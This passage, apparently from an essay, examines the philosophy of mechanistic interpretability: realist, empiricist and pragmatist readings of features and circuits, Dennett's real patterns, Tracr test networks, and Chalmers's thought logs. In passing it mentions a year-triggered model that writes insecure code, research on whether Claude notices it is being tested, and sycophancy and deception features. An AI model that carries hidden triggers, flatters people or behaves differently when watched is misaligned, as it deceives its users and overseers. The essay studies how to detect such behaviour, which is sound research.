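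Researchers can also look for agreement between methods, as Perrin did with Avogadro's number. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice to study neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and looking for what stays the same when the method or the training run changes. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model find different individual features, but each full set covers much the same range of activations. This makes a claim about the whole range safer than a claim about one feature.

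Studies at different scales do not yet agree so closely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons in five language models. A mechanism for one task should be stable across examples of that task and specific to it, but neither kind of circuit was both. The large components were much the same across examples but also across different tasks, while the neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. Even when methods do agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than Perrin's if they share an assumption, such as that the network stores everything linearly.

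The most modest remedy is to claim only what all the surviving accounts share. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A better test can split an equivalence class, but until one does, researchers should not choose between its members.

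Different successful mappings may still agree on much of the computation. In the exclusive-or network for which four of the 56 formulas passed, 12 mappings succeeded in total. All 12 use the same neuron in the first hidden layer to record whether both inputs are 1, but they differ on which of the other two neurons in that layer records whether at least one input is 1. Someone who had seen only these results could be fairly confident about what the first neuron records, but should suspend judgement about the other two.

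How small the class needs to be depends on what the researchers want to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to steer a model may need to know only which group of activations carries a concept, while someone who wants to edit one item of knowledge must find the individual element. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could interpret about half as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of words like "encodes". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

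It may be possible to show that two networks use the same algorithm without saying what the algorithm is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether the activations of a variant of the first network are closer to those of the first network's other variants or to those of the second network's variants. If the two networks work alike, the variant should be closer to the first network's other variants only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer to them, the score is 0.

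Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built the networks with six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method also worked on language models completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Pairs from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, and pairs with one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model scored 0.13, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

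Agreement with known algorithms is good evidence that the method detects something real. For language models, though, the method decides which parts are safe to alter by relying on circuits that other researchers have found, and it compares activations only up to linear transformations. The score could be misleading if a circuit leaves out something important or a network stores information in a non-linear way.

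## Should an account of a network's mechanism be believed or only used?

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in a language model that is stronger when the model answers honestly, and strengthening the pattern makes the model more honest. They may say the pattern stands for honesty. A realist will take this as a claim about what is inside the model. A constructive empiricist will use the claim to predict and control the model without believing it, and a pragmatist will mainly ask whether it helps with a task such as catching lies.

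People can believe one part of a claim about a network's mechanism and doubt another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal pattern that carries the information, from its content, what the pattern represents. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. The vehicle is seldom in dispute. If a feature is 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another, anyone with the weights can calculate it, so it is what MacCorquodale and Meehl call an intervening variable. "The model represents honesty" describes what they call a hypothetical construct, because it could be false even if every measurement of the feature were correct.

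Researchers can find a feature without settling what it represents. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people, and they labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model uses. One way to find out would be to check whether the feature is also active when the model describes someone else's flattery without flattering anyone itself.

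### Explanations inside the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends a realist view. They argue that a network that performs well on new inputs must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and that its internal steps are an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. An account of the network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's own. Describing the table machine as adding in columns gives the right answer for all 10,000 sums, but nothing in the machine matches the carry, so the description is only behaviourally faithful.

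This gives realists something definite to be right or wrong about, but it does not tell them which account to choose. A complete list of a network's activations would match them perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it. But an account short enough to understand leaves out most of the activations, so researchers need a mapping from its variables to the activations, and different mappings can support different accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has only one ideal explanation, though people might still be able to summarise it in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which they call a conjecture.

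*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) makes the more specific claim that language models can have tacit knowledge as defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who denied that neural networks could have it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if the same internal state is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. The column machine tacitly knows that 7 and 8 with no carry give 5 and a carry of 1, because it uses a single stored entry in 155 sums, all of which go wrong if that entry fails. The table machine has a separate entry for each of those sums, so it lacks this knowledge. Researchers can test for tacit knowledge by altering one state and seeing whether all the cases change together.

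### Using a feature without believing in it

According to Joshi and colleagues, a constructive empiricist would treat the features that a sparse autoencoder finds as a way of organising observations, useful for prediction and control, without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. A "deception feature", for example, would be good enough if changing it reliably had the desired effect. A realist would also require it to correspond to something the model computes with. Joshi and colleagues complain that many researchers claim to have met the realist's standard when they have met only the empiricist's. They cite a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed various kinds of linguistic information from BERT's activations and found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

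Pragmatists care less about either standard than about results. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for a problem they care about. It also advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only when these fail. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out how a small network does modular addition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet notices that it is being tested, in which the simple method of adding a pattern to the activations worked better than more complex ones. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year,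 reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

This pragmatism is a policy about what to study, so a realist can share it. Someone can believe that Nanda's small network really uses the Clock algorithm to add and still think that looking for such algorithms in large models is a poor use of time. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and imagined Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The objection is a reason to fund curiosity-driven research, but it does not help anyone decide whether to believe in a particular feature.

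### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a position between realism and instrumentalism in "Real Patterns" (1991). On his view, a pattern in data is real if using it makes it possible to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Such a description usually helps with prediction too.

One of his examples was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off in steps. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is already on and exactly two of them are. A shape of five cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A full record of a glider crossing a grid of 300 by 300 cells for 1,000 steps has 90 million entries. Anyone who recognises the glider can predict at once that it will move 250 cells diagonally, although the rule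 does not mention gliders.

Futrell and Mahowald apply Dennett's idea to grammar. They hold that linguists' theories describe real patterns in what people and language models do with language, even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to a rule of grammar. Nefdt and Ladyman, commenting on this work, suggested that it gets Dennett's idea backwards. In the Game of Life, a simple rule produces complex patterns, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's account, a messy mechanism produces patterns that a tidy theory can describe. Nefdt and Ladyman also asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head.

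Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, and probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to this belief. Ascribing beliefs to people still helps predict what they will do. The comparison answers the first objection, because Dennett's test does not require anything simple underneath. It is less clear that the comparison answers the second, since a pattern in what people say might exist without being a fact about any one speaker's brain.

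Another commentator, Millière, was sympathetic to the use of real patterns but thought that Futrell and Mahowald might be understating what interpretability methods can reveal about how a model performs a linguistic task. Futrell and Mahowald replied that interventions can show, for instance, that a network handles related constructions with shared structure. They doubted that such experiments would cleanly identify one algorithm as the real one, and added that we will not find tidy algorithms in brains either.

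Systems with very different mechanisms can pass Dennett's test. The adding machine's 155 wrong sums form a real pattern, because "7 and 8 with no carry come out one too high" is much shorter than a list of 155 errors. The pattern would be just as real if 155 separate faults in a table machine produced it. Davies's definition of tacit knowledge distinguishes the two machines, but Dennett's test does not if it is applied only to the sums. A follower of Dennett could also apply it to the results of repairs. Repairing one entry would correct all 155 sums in the column machine but only one in the table machine. A network's outputs can therefore fit a rule that its mechanism does not follow.

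### Which reasons for agnosticism carry over?

Van Fraassen is agnostic about electrons because nobody can observe them. Nobody can see the electric charges that store a network's activations either, but a person could in principle calculate the activations on paper. An agnostic who doubted them would also have to doubt the results of any computer calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can measure a network's activations exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which physicists cannot do with particles.

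The same doubts arise when researchers choose higher-level variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit them to explain what the network does. Several accounts may pass the same tests, and there may be others that nobody has thought of, just as nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm when Nanda and colleagues described the Clock.

The field has also already abandoned some of its own posits, which invites an argument like Laudan's. Joshi and colleagues describe how researchers first treated single neurons as features, then found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find, but these leave part of the activations unexplained and can merge concepts that tend to occur together. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*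 (2025), a sceptical commentary, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. A realist can reply that the change from neurons to combinations of neurons kept the earlier successes, since a single neuron is a combination in which every other neuron has zero weight.

A structural realist would believe only what all adequate accounts share, and Joshi and colleagues recommend something similar. They compare sets of features to systems of coordinates. A village 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of a town can also be described as 5 kilometres away, about 53° north of east. Neither description is the true one, and both give the same distance between any two places. Similarly, two sets of features might describe the same activations, and a structural realist would believe only what does not depend on which set is used.

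Newman's objection to structural realism closely resembles a problem for neural networks. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that if any mapping is allowed, saying that a network shares an algorithm's structure means little. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by tying structure to particular interactions, such as varying the input or altering the activations. What counts as shared structure then depends on which experiments researchers can do, and a new experiment may reveal differences that earlier ones missed.

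Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A realist can accept much of this, because hearts and heart cells both exist. But this reasoning does not resolve a contradiction between two accounts at the same level, such as one that says a neuron records "at least one input is 1" and another that says it records "both inputs are 1".

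### Networks that contain a known algorithm

Interpretability researchers can test their methods on a network they have built to carry out an algorithm of their choice. Physicists had no comparable test of their evidence for atoms, because they could not build a piece of matter without atoms. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. In one of their examples, the network computes, at each point in a sequence of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "x, a, c, x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer marks each letter as x or not, and a later layer averages the marks. Someone testing an interpretability method on this network knows in advance which intermediate values the method should find, and where.

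Sun and Toneva used the same strategy when they tested networks with six known algorithms. Without those tests, they could not have told whether a middling similarity score for two language models meant that the models used the same algorithm or different ones.

Such tests can also provide numbers missing from the no-miracles argument. Researchers can try a method on networks that use a carry and on networks that do not, and measure how often it reports a carry in each group. They would still need to know the base rate, or how common carrying is among the networks they want to study.

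The measured rates may not apply to ordinary networks either. Tracr builds networks from known algorithms and normally gives each variable its own place, whereas training often spreads a variable over many neurons that also do other things. A method that fails on a Tracr network is unlikely to be reliable on a language model, but passing this easier test doesn't show that it will be.

### Predicting behaviour in untested conditions

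The difference between believing an account and using it matters mainly because developers have to decide whether to release a model into conditions that nobody has tested. Some realists say that only knowledge of the true mechanism can justify predictions about such conditions, while pragmatists reply that a well-tested predictive model may justify them just as well.

Joshi and colleagues make a version of the realist argument against Google DeepMind's approach. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. They cite several methods that worked in tests and then failed elsewhere. For example, researchers have edited a fact in a model, but the model gave its original answer again when they rephrased the question.

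One of their examples, in which sentiment and topic always change together, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activations record whether a review is positive (s = 1) or negative (s = −1), and whether it is about a restaurant (t = 1) or a hotel (t = −1). In the test data, all the positive reviews are about restaurants and all the negative ones are about hotels. Three possible detectors of sentiment then perform equally well:

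| What the detector reads | Positive, restaurant | Negative, hotel | Positive, hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| t | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (s + t) / 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

More reviews of the first two kinds would never distinguish the detectors, but one positive review of a hotel does. A pragmatist can collect such reviews and then trust the detector that passes, without deciding whether the model has a concept of sentiment. Researchers can therefore extrapolate safely without being realists. They have to exclude the accounts that would fail in the new conditions, but they don't have to choose among accounts that would make the same predictions there. A constructive empiricist can extrapolate too, since empirical adequacy covers situations that nobody has observed.

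Realists have a stronger argument about how to choose the tests. Nobody can vary everything, and an account of the mechanism suggests what to vary. For example, someone who found a component that responds to the year in the model trained to write insecure code when the year was 2024 would know to test other years. An agnostic could follow the same lead while treating the component as a useful fiction. But if such leads often exposed previously unknown failures, the simplest explanation would be that the components really do what researchers think they do. This inference to the best explanation concerns particular networks, so it avoids the problems of defending science as a whole.

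Knowing part of the true mechanism is still not enough to predict what a system will do in new conditions. A column machine that stops after two columns does use a carry, but someone who learned this from two-digit sums might wrongly expect it to add 347 and 238 correctly. Similarly, an account based on ordinary prompts can miss a component that was inactive during all of them. Realists and pragmatists both need evidence that new conditions will not activate other parts of the network. Researchers who study causation use the term transportability for the question of when a causal relation found in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have largely not yet adopted the tools for answering it.

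The history of physics gives some support to both sides. Engineers still use Newton's theory of gravity for most spacecraft, although physicists no longer think it is strictly true. Astronomers discovered one of its limits by observation, as a pragmatist would expect, when they found that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than the theory predicts. But Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy and correctly predicted another failure of Newton's theory, in how much the sun bends starlight.

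### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Chalmers proposes going beyond algorithms to "propositional interpretability", which describes a system in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals. He imagines a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

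Such a log would need to record whole propositions as well as concepts. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers describes some progress on this problem. In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to identify which belonged together. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

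The log must also identify the model's attitude to each proposition. A model that represents a war breaking out might believe this has happened, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it. Researchers can train probes for beliefs in simple artificial settings because they know which propositions are true there, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals.

We also need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Philosophers usually appeal to the information that the state carries, the way the system uses it, or both, but none of their theories is complete. Chalmers discusses an example from 2022, when Kevin Meng and colleagues located the activations that led a language model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited the model so that it said Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given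 the prompt "Rome has a tower called". Without a complete theory of content, someone could know every step of the computation and still be unsure whether the model believed that the tower was in Rome.

Even a complete theory of this kind might need facts from outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid called "water" looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. He argued that its inhabitants' thoughts are about that liquid, even if everything relevant inside their heads is the same as in ours. If he was right, a system's computation does not determine what its beliefs are about. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment. Where these are unknown, he suggests using descriptions that depend much less on them, such as "the clear liquid around here".

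Chalmers wants to avoid settling whether AI systems have minds, so he allows "generalised" attitudes that do not require one. Even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This makes the project easier to start, but it also means that a log of a system's attitudes would show less. An entry that gives a model the goal of winning might mean only that the model tends to choose winning moves. Chalmers accepts that describing the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than listing its attitudes. He values the attitudes because they can give reasons for what the system does and capture generalisations that the algorithm leaves out.

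Someone could therefore accept that a network runs a particular algorithm and remain agnostic about whether it has beliefs. A follower of Dennett could instead hold that the beliefs are real patterns, even though no one has found an algorithm that fits the network. An entry in the log might then be correct even if no single component of the network corresponded to it.
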